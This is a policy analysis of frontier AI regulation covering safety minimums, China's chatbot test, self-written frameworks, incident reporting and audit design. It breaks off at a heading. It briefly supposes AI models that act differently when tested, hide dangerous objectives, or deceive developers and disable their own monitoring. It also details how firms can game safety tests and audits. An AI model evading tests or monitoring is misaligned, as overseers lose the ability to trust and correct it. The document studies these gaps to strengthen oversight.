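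The game has only one upstream developer, so the downstream developer cannot switch suppliers. If there were several, a developer that invested nothing would leave its customer with a profit of 0.0049, while a rival offering a model at 0.25 would leave the same customer with 0.1875. Competition could therefore prevent a weak minimum from backfiring, provided that customers can tell which model is safer and switch at low cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a related case in which unsafe models impose costs on downstream firms, so the provider can charge more for safer ones. In that case, competition among the downstream firms generally raises safety investment. However, competition between upstream developers could weaken the commitment result if the minimum binds one of them but not a competitor that sells a cheaper model.

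For frontier AI, the most doubtful assumption is that customers pay for safety. A clinic will pay for a chatbot that doesn't invent drug doses, but it has little reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger using the underlying model to design a pathogen. If customers pay nothing for a protection, the developers in the game provide none of it without a rule, so no minimum can reduce it, and neither company gains from a mandate. Both theorems therefore apply much less to the catastrophic risks that frontier laws address, and the case for a minimum rests on protecting outsiders.

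### Rewarding safety above the minimum

If customers won't pay for extra safety, a company has no reason to exceed the minimum. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, prove this for a simple case in which a regulator bars every model below a safety threshold. Each developer either spends just enough to meet the threshold or submits nothing. They propose a contest in which developers submit their models before release. The regulator rejects those below the threshold and pairs the rest at random, and the safer model in each pair wins a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval.

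Each developer knows what the premium is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the others. If that value is *v*, its best strategy is to spend

*p* + *vH*(*v*) − ∫₀ᵛ *H*(*z*) d*z*,

where *p* is the cost of meeting the threshold and *H*(*v*) is the share of competitors who value the premium at less than *v*. Suppose that valuations are spread evenly between zero and $50 million. A developer that values the premium at $40 million outbids 80% of its competitors, so its expected prize is $32 million. The integral comes to $16 million, so the developer spends $16 million more than the threshold requires.

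Faster approval could be a valuable premium that costs the government little. If each day is worth $5 million, as in the earlier example, releasing a model 30 days sooner is worth $150 million. But under the current frontier laws, regulators have no approval process to speed up.

Bornstein and colleagues report that the auction raises spending on compliance by up to about 20% and participation by up to about 15%. Both figures come from calculations with assumed distributions of company valuations, so they are not evidence of how real developers would respond. The paper's one experiment with trained models tests a narrower assumption, that safer models cost more to make. The researchers trained image classifiers to identify gender. When they raised the share of training images from an under-represented racial group from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness fell from 22.55 to 9.38. This supports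 the assumption for this kind of fairness, which is very different from preventing catastrophic misuse.

The auction also relies more on accurate tests than a plain minimum does, because every extra point improves a company's chance of winning. Under a fixed threshold, a company has no reason to inflate its score once it has passed. Bornstein and colleagues leave a realistic method of evaluation to future work and suggest audits and the threat of legal action to keep developers honest.

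A regulator can instead raise safety investment through audits and fines or through subsidies. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, audits and fines need no extra public money but reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety and profits but cost taxpayers money. An auction that pays in tax credits also has a public cost, but limits it by rewarding only half of the developers that pass.

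### The case for and against binding downstream developers

Laufer and colleagues assume that a downstream developer can only keep or improve the safety of the model it receives. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites several studies in which fine-tuning cheaply undid a model's safety training while leaving most of its abilities intact. In one, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets accidentally weakened safeguards. The upstream-only row of the table is therefore too optimistic. A law can make the upstream developer reach 0.5, but the downstream developer may then lower the model's safety instead of adding 0.25.

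Downstream developers can also make a model more capable, through techniques such as fine-tuning and giving it access to tools. In research cited by Williams and colleagues, most of the techniques studied raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If the law binds only upstream developers, the regulator cannot act directly against a dangerous modification. An upstream developer might also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.

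However, there are far too many downstream developers to supervise closely. Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for running and adapting OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs are a heavier burden for small companies, and some may ignore the rules because they expect no one to check. A company that can use a model only through its developer's servers may also know too little about the model to assess the risks. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases of modifications causing concrete harm, and they suggest this is partly because a causal link is hard to prove.

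One alternative is to make upstream developers control what others do with their models. They can monitor fine-tuning, vet customers, cap additional training and cut off anyone who removes safeguards. Most of this is impractical once a developer has published the model's weights, since anyone can then modify a copy on their own machines. Such a rule may also encourage upstream developers to ban useful changes or watch their customers too closely.

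Williams and colleagues conclude that governments should start with upstream duties and voluntary guidance, then add narrow downstream duties if modified models cause enough harm. Under the test they sketch, a downstream developer would be covered if the original model already falls under the law and the developer either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had some other reason to believe that its change could create unacceptable risk. Such reasons would include a warning from the upstream developer or a very large amount of extra training. Covered companies would register and show either that their changes do not raise the risk to an unacceptable level or that they have dealt with the risk.

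This kind of duty should be less likely to backfire than the minimum in Laufer and colleagues' example. That minimum applies to the finished product, so the downstream developer must do whatever safety work the upstream developer skips. A company that only has to show that its own changes are safe doesn't have to do that work, so its supplier gains nothing by skipping it. The proposed test would still miss some dangerous modifications, because a company that accidentally weakens safeguards with harmless data and no warning has neither changed them knowingly nor had reason to suspect a problem.

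## How a developer can pass the test without making the model safe

In Laufer and colleagues' game, safety is a number that everyone can measure. A real regulator has to pick a test that stands in for safety, and a developer can then work on passing the test rather than on making the model safe. Governments have set the standard in two ways. China's regulators wrote a numerical test for chatbots, with fixed pass marks. California, New York and Illinois let each large developer write its own standard and then hold the developer to it.

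### China's numerical test

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a service that could shape public opinion to undergo a safety assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The test first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. The Standardization Administration of China made it a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard took effect on November 1, 2025 and kept the main pass marks.

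| Subject of the test | Minimum question bank | Minimum random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to risky questions | 2,000 questions covering 31 risks | 1,000 questions graded by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |
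| Training data | – | 4,000 items checked by people, 10% of all data by software | 96% clean in the human check, 98% in the software check |

Developers must refresh the question banks at least once a month. The limit on refusals prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything, because such a chatbot would get full marks in the second row but fail the third.

The standard mainly concerns content. Eight of the 31 risks are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion of state power or harming the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of individual rights such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. None of the 31 covers weapons design, cyberattacks or loss of human control. One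 general sentence in the 2024 document tells developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in making malware or biological and chemical weapons, but the document sets no test for any of this. The standard is therefore much more useful here as an example of a fixed test than as a model for regulating catastrophic risk.

The developer builds the question banks itself. Under the 2024 document, it may also grade itself if its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal review sign the report, which goes into the filing. The CAC also does its own testing. Chinese lawyers interviewed in 2024 for Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* described companies giving the authorities test accounts before release and fine-tuning the model, sometimes over several rounds, until the CAC was satisfied. One lawyer said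 a company can't really fail, because it just adjusts the model and tries again. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024, but it doesn't publish rejections, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate.

A developer can still be penalized if its service fails after passing the test. The Interim Measures require a company that discovers illegal output to stop it, retrain the model and report it. Authorities can issue warnings, order corrections, and suspend the service if the company refuses or the breach is serious. The national standard also calls for continuous monitoring and a new in-house assessment after every important update. Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers do this. The public registry lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. The translators of the 2025 standard, at Georgetown University's Center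 for Security and Emerging Technology, doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

### Preparing for a known test

China's test has created a small industry of agencies that coach companies to pass it, which 9to5Mac (2025) compares to preparation for the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Coaching can make a model safer if the model learns to handle a whole type of dangerous question, but a developer can also train it to handle only the particular questions in the test's question bank. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, but doesn't include an instruction to keep the training questions separate from the ones used for grading.

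A model that has learned only the wording of the test may fail when the wording changes. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes to a prompt's form that preserved its meaning made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

A developer can also pass without any special training, because the score is the share of all questions the model gets right. Suppose the developer's bank has 2,000 questions, including the minimum of 20 for each of the seven risks to individual rights. Those 140 questions are 7% of the bank. A model that gets all of them wrong and everything else right scores 93% and passes, even though it will defame anyone on request.

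A developer can also pad the test with easy questions. The minimum numbers for each risk add up to 1,130, which leaves the developer free to choose the other 870. If those are so easy that the model answers them all safely, it can give bad answers to 17% of the hard questions and still score about 90.4%. A developer that grades itself can also draw more than one sample. A model that answers 89% of a 2,000-question bank safely should fail, but a random sample of 1,000 of those questions will reach 90% about 9% of the time. After ten samples, the developer has about a 60% chance of having at least one pass to report.

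The CAC's own testing makes these tricks less useful, and companies seem to take it seriously. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) quotes a press report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, far more than the written minimum. Euronews (2024) reported that the rules had led the most popular Chinese chatbots to decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. So a numerical test can change what models do, at least on subjects that the regulator cares about and checks itself. The CAC can also keep a service off the market until the agency is satisfied, a power that regulators under the American frontier laws lack.

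### Standards that developers write themselves

Because a developer covered by SB 53 writes its own framework, it can make the standard easy before it does any testing.

A developer can pass the test by choosing a favourable metric. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete more than half of a set of tasks relevant to biological weapons, and a model succeeds at each task on 5% of attempts. If the developer allows one attempt per task, the model scores about 5%. If the developer allows 20 attempts per task and counts any success, the same model scores about 64% and needs the safeguards. Both scores are truthful, but the first understates the risk because someone planning an attack can try more than once.

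A developer can also narrow the scope of the test by leaving out the search and coding tools that customers will get, or by treating a series of upgrades as one model that it has already assessed. SB 53 leaves some room for the upgrade approach, because the developer must explain how it decides when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures.

The developer can also write promises that are almost impossible to break. The invented examples below show how much harder a case against the developer becomes as the wording gets looser.

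| Promise in the framework | What a prosecutor would have to prove |
|---|---|
| "We will run this test on every model and will not release one that scores above 20%." | The company skipped the test, or released a model that scored above 20% |
| "We will run appropriate tests on significant new models." | The model was significant, and the tests were inappropriate |
| "We will consider further safeguards where warranted." | The model warranted safeguards, and nobody considered them |

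The law gives developers a reason to move down this table. A company can face a penalty for departing from its own framework, and a vague framework contains few specific commitments to break. In the earlier model, vague wording pushes *q*, the chance of punishment for complying only with the letter, towards zero. A careful lawyer would probably advise a client to promise less, even if the client's engineers intended to do everything in the first row.

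Developers have reasons to promise more. Customers, employees and outside reviewers can compare published frameworks, and a specific promise is more convincing. Developers also know their models better than any legislature does, and they can change a test as soon as it becomes outdated. A self-written standard works well for a company that wants to be held to one, but it does little to constrain the companies that don't, which are the ones a mandatory minimum is supposed to reach.

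Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York's abandoned ban on deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Developers could not write this standard for themselves, but the original act did not say how much risk was unreasonable. A developer could have met the standard on paper by filing a memo that called its risks reasonable. A court would not have had to accept that memo, whereas a court applying SB 53 has to start from the framework that the company wrote. The ban could therefore have been very strong, but only if somebody challenged the developer.

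### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

The best-known case of a company cheating on a safety test is Volkswagen's. American regulators measured exhaust emissions in a laboratory, where a car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could recognise this test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), it used signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. The software ran the full emissions controls during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen installed it in about 11 million cars worldwide.

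Road tests helped expose the cheating, which more laboratory tests of the same kind would have missed. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable equipment. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so Volkswagen could hardly argue that the limit was impossible to meet on the road.

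Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions on the road. When the EPA and California refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation, the company admitted what it had done. This was in September 2015, about sixteen months after the university published its results.

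A developer could do something similar on purpose, for example by switching on stricter filters for accounts that belong to a regulator. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, even if nobody designed them to. Volkswagen's cheating was easier to detect in one respect, because an engineer with the right equipment can measure a car's nitrogen oxide emissions on any trip. Nobody can measure a frontier model's contribution to the risk of a pandemic by observing a day of ordinary use.

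### What a passed test can prove

Even an honest test can only rule out failure rates above a limit that depends on the number of questions. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it answers *n* randomly chosen questions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so after 1,000 answers without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate on questions of this kind is below about 0.3%. Levy and Perl note that aircraft makers must show a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour for critical functions such as flight control. Showing a one-in-a-billion failure rate for an AI model by this method would take about three billion tests without a failure.

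Levy and Perl want regulators to use statistics of this kind to certify AI systems before deployment. A public authority would decide how often a system may fail (δ) and over what range of inputs (ε). A tester would then calculate an upper limit on the true failure rate and compare it with δ. The developer could no longer choose its own threshold, which would address much of the weakness in self-written standards.

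The tester would use two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need no access to the model's internals. RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a road, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records how confident the model is in the most likely wrong answer. It then fits a normal (bell-shaped) curve to these scores, transforming them first if necessary, and uses the tail of the curve to estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer. It can therefore estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample, but the estimate is reliable only if the scores follow the curve, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that they don't always.

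gRoMA repeats this for many inputs of the same category and averages the results. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error in the average:

P(|estimate − true value| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2e^(−2*nt*²).

A tester needs about 18,400 inputs to be 95% sure that the estimate is within one percentage point of the true value, and about 1.8 million to be equally sure that it is within a tenth of a percentage point.

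The evidence that RoMA works comes from small systems. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, where the exact answer can be computed, its estimates were within 1% of it and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. Frontier models are far larger, and it isn't clear that any random sample of prompts would represent everything people will ask them.

The bigger problem for frontier regulation is that RoMA measures accidental errors and does not cover deliberate attacks. A low average failure rate, though good evidence about a braking system, is poor evidence about a model's resistance to misuse. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, the model would easily pass a test that allows one failure in a thousand. But an attacker searches for the prompt that works and can post it online, where almost everyone who tries it will succeed.

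*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes a more basic objection. Behavioural tests examine only what a model does. A model that hides a dangerous property during testing produces the same results as a model that doesn't have it, so passing cannot show that the property is absent. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden objective that it would conceal perfectly. The model would pass every test whether or not it had the objective, so the chance is still 5% after testing. The paper calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

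Their objection is narrower than the paper's title suggests. They accept that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability and are often adequate for moderate risks such as demographic bias. Their objection also depends on how well the model conceals the property. If the property showed in one test out of every hundred, 300 independent tests would catch it about 95% of the time. But a regulator has no direct way of knowing how often it shows.

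### Making hollow passes harder

Keeping the questions secret stops a developer from training on them, but one simulation suggests that a secret test can still measure the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated six AI companies, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks (standard tests). The companies could spend money on the abilities that raised their scores or on those that customers needed. Keeping the questions and their weighting private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. In those cases, withholding part of the test shifted credit towards abilities that mattered less to those customers. The paper presents the simulation as a source of hypotheses, so the results are little guide to the size of the effect in a real market.

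Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for honest companies to comply, because they can't tell what the regulator wants. Euronews reported that one Chinese company told the *Financial Times* its model had failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed only after some guesswork. Companies can also gradually work out what the test contains by retaking it, since they learn something from each rejection. A regulator could limit the number of attempts, or change the questions each time if it had enough specialists to keep writing good ones.

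One remedy is to test products in real use, which is how Volkswagen was caught. The European Union made road tests part of approval for new car types in 2017. Road conditions vary more than laboratory conditions, which makes the results noisier, so lawmakers initially let diesel cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road.

The equivalent for an AI model would be to examine a sample of real conversations or to send test prompts through ordinary customer accounts. Testing through ordinary accounts is cheap and would expose special treatment of regulators. Real conversations contain private information, and serious misuse is so rare that a modest sample would probably miss it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, most use takes place on other people's computers, and the developer has no record of those conversations. Testing after release also comes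 too late to prevent a harm that takes only one successful attempt.

Seth and Sankarapu would add evidence from inside the model. One technique is a linear probe, a statistical classifier that detects patterns in the model's internal activity associated with, for example, deception. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a probe performed that well on whole models, a clean result would reduce the regulator's 5% suspicion, which behavioural tests left unchanged, to under 0.3%. That assumption is generous because researchers built the probes for known examples of deception, and a new kind might look different.

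Inspectors would also need access to the model's weights and internal activity, which outside evaluators don't usually get, and each additional person with access raises the risk of theft. If the law set a pass mark for probes, developers could train models to satisfy them, and passing would again fail to show that a model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu say that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. They propose adding the methods to voluntary testing arrangements and limiting how much laws rely on behavioural evidence, which seems about right at this stage.

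### Specific rules and broad duties

Volkswagen's cars met the numerical emissions limit in the official test. The United States could still punish the company because its law also banned "defeat devices", meaning equipment that weakens pollution controls in normal driving. The ban applied however a car recognised the test, so regulators didn't have to predict which method a manufacturer would use.

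Frontier AI law could likewise combine specific rules with a broad duty. The rules would set out the tests a developer must run, and the duty would require reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, or at least prohibit making a model look safer in tests than it is in use. California's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk already covers some of this conduct. A developer that trained a model on the test questions and then presented the score as proof of safety might violate the ban, but one that accurately reported the results of a weak test probably would not.

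A broad duty lets courts punish a company that complies only with the letter of the rules, which specific rules alone often don't allow. It also makes courts more likely to punish an honest company by mistake, which weakens deterrence, as in the earlier model. Even if a company that complied only with the letter were 10 percentage points more likely to be punished than one that did the real work, California's $1 million maximum fine would make the difference in their expected fines at most $100,000. A vague duty with a small fine would create legal uncertainty for companies and give them almost no reason to improve.

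Lawmakers can reduce the uncertainty by treating a company that follows the specific rules as having met the broad duty. If that protection is absolute, it also covers a company that follows the rules without making its model safe, and the broad duty adds nothing. The EU compromises by combining broad duties with a detailed Code. In negligence cases, American courts have generally refused to let an industry set its own standard of care. In *T. J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Negligence law also applies to AI developers, but usually only after someone has been harmed.

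A sensible compromise would protect a developer that passes the required tests unless it knew, or had good reason to know, that the results were misleading. This would let honest companies rely on the rules without protecting those that trained their models on the test questions. Because outsiders cannot tell a misleading pass from an honest one, a regulator would need the developer's training records and internal messages to prove what the developer knew.

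## How breaches are found after release

The developer holds most of the evidence of a breach, including the training records and internal messages that would prove a passing test result was misleading. A regulator can demand documents, as the European Commission does with its requests for information, but it first has to know what to ask for. It may learn that from the company's own incident reports, its employees, outside researchers, auditors or inspectors who work inside the company.

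Several weak channels can together make discovery fairly likely, which raises *q*, the chance of punishment for complying only with the letter of the requirements. If four channels each had a 15% chance of exposing a breach and worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 48%. Channels are rarely independent, though. If a company skips a test and keeps no record of the decision, auditors and inspectors may both miss it, and only the staff involved will know.

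### Incident reports

California and Illinois count their reporting deadlines from different events. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. The statute that the Illinois General Assembly passed gives a developer 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Suppose an engineer finds strong signs on March 1 that a model has deceived its developer and disabled its own monitoring, and investigators confirm it on April 1. In Illinois, the report is probably due on March 4. In California, the company can argue that it discovered the incident in April and has until mid-April to report it.

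Suspicion is also enough to require a report under the EU's Code of Practice. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model caused or may reasonably have caused it. Less urgent incidents have deadlines of up to 15 days. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out that the Code's criteria for reporting are unclear, which gives companies some leeway.

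The American reports can be very short, with just the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The Code calls for much more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement, the root cause and the corrective actions, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. A regulator might learn from a root cause analysis that the developer had skipped a safeguard promised in its framework, which a short and plain statement is unlikely to reveal.

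In every case the developer decides whether an event qualifies, and it can only report what it notices. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that early signs of an incident are often scattered, and that companies may have lost or overwritten them before learning of the incident. A developer with good monitoring will therefore have more to report than one without it. If regulators treat a long list of incidents as a sign of bad behaviour, they give companies a reason to stop looking for them. The Commission has tried to avoid this by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

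The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents in the media, research papers and incident databases, and to let users and downstream developers report them. The American laws let the public report incidents directly to the state. In California and Illinois, officials must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so outsiders will mostly have to rely on anonymised annual summaries. California's first summary is due in January 2027 and Illinois's in January 2029.

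Even perfect incident reporting would miss most breaches, because a developer can ignore its framework for years without an accident. California and Illinois partly address this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets, even if nothing has gone wrong. However, the state still relies on developers to report on themselves.

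### Employees and outside researchers

An employee can reveal what the company knew. Suppose a developer tests a model for biological weapons risk with its search tool switched off, because the launch is on Friday and the full test takes a week. The published score is accurate and would look normal to an outsider, but the engineer who ran the test knows what was left out and who made that decision.

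Illinois forbids developers to punish such an employee for reporting to the state, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate, or to use a contract to stop her from reporting. She is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share the reports each quarter with all officers and directors except those accused in them.

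The act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Others must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The act does not protect reports made to journalists or outside researchers. Anonymity may also offer little protection in a small team, since a manager who knows that four people saw the test can probably guess who reported it. If the framework allows the developer to leave out the search tool, the engineer has no violation to report and must instead show a substantial danger, which is much harder.

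Outside researchers can compare a company's published promises with its product without anyone's permission. They can notice a missing transparency report, or find that a released model answers questions that the developer says it refuses. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a safety test or whether the company softened a bad result. Researchers also can't see models that a developer uses only internally. Developers can close researchers' accounts, so the paper proposes legal protection for good-faith safety research.

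A researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards may not have found a breach of the state laws if the company promised only to test those safeguards and did so.

### When the company knows the audit schedule

Auditors can check a company regularly without waiting for someone to come forward. But a company that knows when they are coming can behave well on those days. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports one number to a regulator in each of 12 rounds. They based the timing of the rounds on the six-monthly reports that the EU's Digital Services Act requires from very large online platforms. For a frontier developer, the number might be the share of dangerous requests that its model refuses. The true rate drifts slightly from round to round, and in some rounds the auditor compares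 the reported rate with the true one.

A small difference could be chance, so the auditor flags a report only if the difference exceeds the usual 95% margin of error:

1.96 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*),

where *m* is the reported rate and *n* is the number of observations behind it. If the company reports a rate of 50% from 1,000 observations, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3 percentage points. With 100 observations, it is about 10 points. If the true rate is 45%, the company has overstated it by 5 points. The auditor flags the report based on 1,000 observations but has to accept the one based on 100.

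The company therefore has two ways to cheat. It can overstate the rate only in rounds without an audit, or it can overstate it in every round and use a small sample. More frequent audits reduce the first kind of cheating but not the second, because the auditor has to treat the 5-point gap as noise. The table shows when the simulated auditor flagged the company under three policies, each with a schedule the company knew.

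| What the company does | Audit every third round | Audit every third round, minimum sample of 500 | Audit every fourth round, then escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstates by 5 points in every round | First audit | First audit | First audit |
| Overstates by 5 points only between audits | Never | Never | Never |
| Overstates by 5 points and cuts the sample from 1,000 to 100 | Never | First audit | Never |

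Requiring a minimum sample fixes the problem of small samples. By the formula, an auditor needs at least 385 observations to flag a 5-point overstatement at a reported rate of 50%, and about 9,600 to flag a 1-point overstatement. But the auditor will also flag an honest company that has too few cases to reach the minimum.

Under escalation, an auditor who sees a gap of more than 4 points checks every later round. Against a company that always overstated, this halved the misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with auditing every third round. It achieved much less against small samples, where the auditor did eight audits instead of the planned two and still couldn't formally flag the company. A company that was honest on the scheduled dates never triggered the extra audits.

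Keeping audit dates secret worked much better against a company that timed its cheating. When the auditor chose four of the 12 rounds at random but announced them, the company could be honest in those four and escape detection in all 30 simulated runs. When the auditor kept the dates secret, it caught the company in every run, after an average of 1.3 rounds if the company always overstated and 2.1 if it tried to guess the dates. A company that cheats less often is harder to catch. Four secret audits have a one-in-three chance of catching a company that cheats in only one of the 12 rounds, and about a 75% chance if it cheats in three.

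Each extra audit also gives an honest company another chance to fail. About one honest report in 20 falls outside a 95% margin by luck, so four audits would wrongly flag an honest company at least once about 19% of the time. Burnat and Davidson widened the margin, which kept this rate to 6.5% or less. But the auditor then took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a company that calculated its number in five defensible ways and reported the best one. In the earlier model's terms, the wider margin lowers *s*, the risk to honest companies, but also lowers *q* somewhat.

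These data are all synthetic. Burnat and Davidson chose the 5-point overstatement and the tenfold cut in sample size to make the two weaknesses appear. The simulated company gains nothing by cheating and pays no fine, and the auditor always knows the true rate, which a frontier auditor would not. The simulation can therefore show which audit rules leave which gaps open, but not how often real companies exploit those gaps.

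Unlike the simulated auditor, an auditor of a frontier AI developer can look back through the company's records. If the developer skips a test in March, an auditor who arrives in December can find out, as long as the company kept its logs honestly. A duty to keep records can therefore partly replace frequent audits. It is less useful for practices that leave few traces, such as how carefully staff read alerts from a monitoring system.

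### Evidence from factories and workplaces

The simulated auditor is also honest, whereas a real one may worry about losing a client. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested how much this matters in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

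The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to a new system for two years. These factories no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a pollution standard. The factories they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, so more honest audits improved compliance as well as reporting. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

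*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) examines workplace safety inspections in California. Inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident or a complaint, so a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected workplaces would associate inspections with danger. However, the state's workplace safety agency also chose some workplaces in hazardous industries at random. The researchers compared 409 workplaces randomly inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the uninspected workplaces, injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected ones, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales.

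The lesson from Gujarat about choosing and paying auditors applies fairly directly to AI. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for administering their laws. A state could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. A second team could also repeat a sample of the auditor's model evaluations, though it would have more trouble checking a judgement, such as whether a safeguard was "appropriate", than a pollution reading from a chimney.

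The results from California are harder to apply to frontier AI. Its inspectors could enter a workplace, look for specific hazards and penalise the employer, but none of the American frontier laws sets up routine government inspections of that kind. Workplace injuries are also common enough to count, whereas nobody could measure a 9.4% fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe. There are too few large developers to run a similar experiment across companies. A regulator could still choose at random which models, weeks or promises in a framework to examine, making it harder for a developer to prepare only the parts it expects someone to check.

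### Annual audits in Illinois

The Illinois law requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have delayed its audit requirement until 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

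The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety and must receive all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read that material on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

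To keep auditors independent, the law bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bars fees that depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories did under the old system in Gujarat. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is guaranteed.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but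 the evidence needed to justify the lawsuit might be redacted.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the statute and its own framework, so an audit makes it much more likely that someone will find out if the developer skipped a test it promised in its framework. An audit can do little about vague promises, and better detection gives a cautious lawyer another reason to write them.

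### Grading how much an audit can prove

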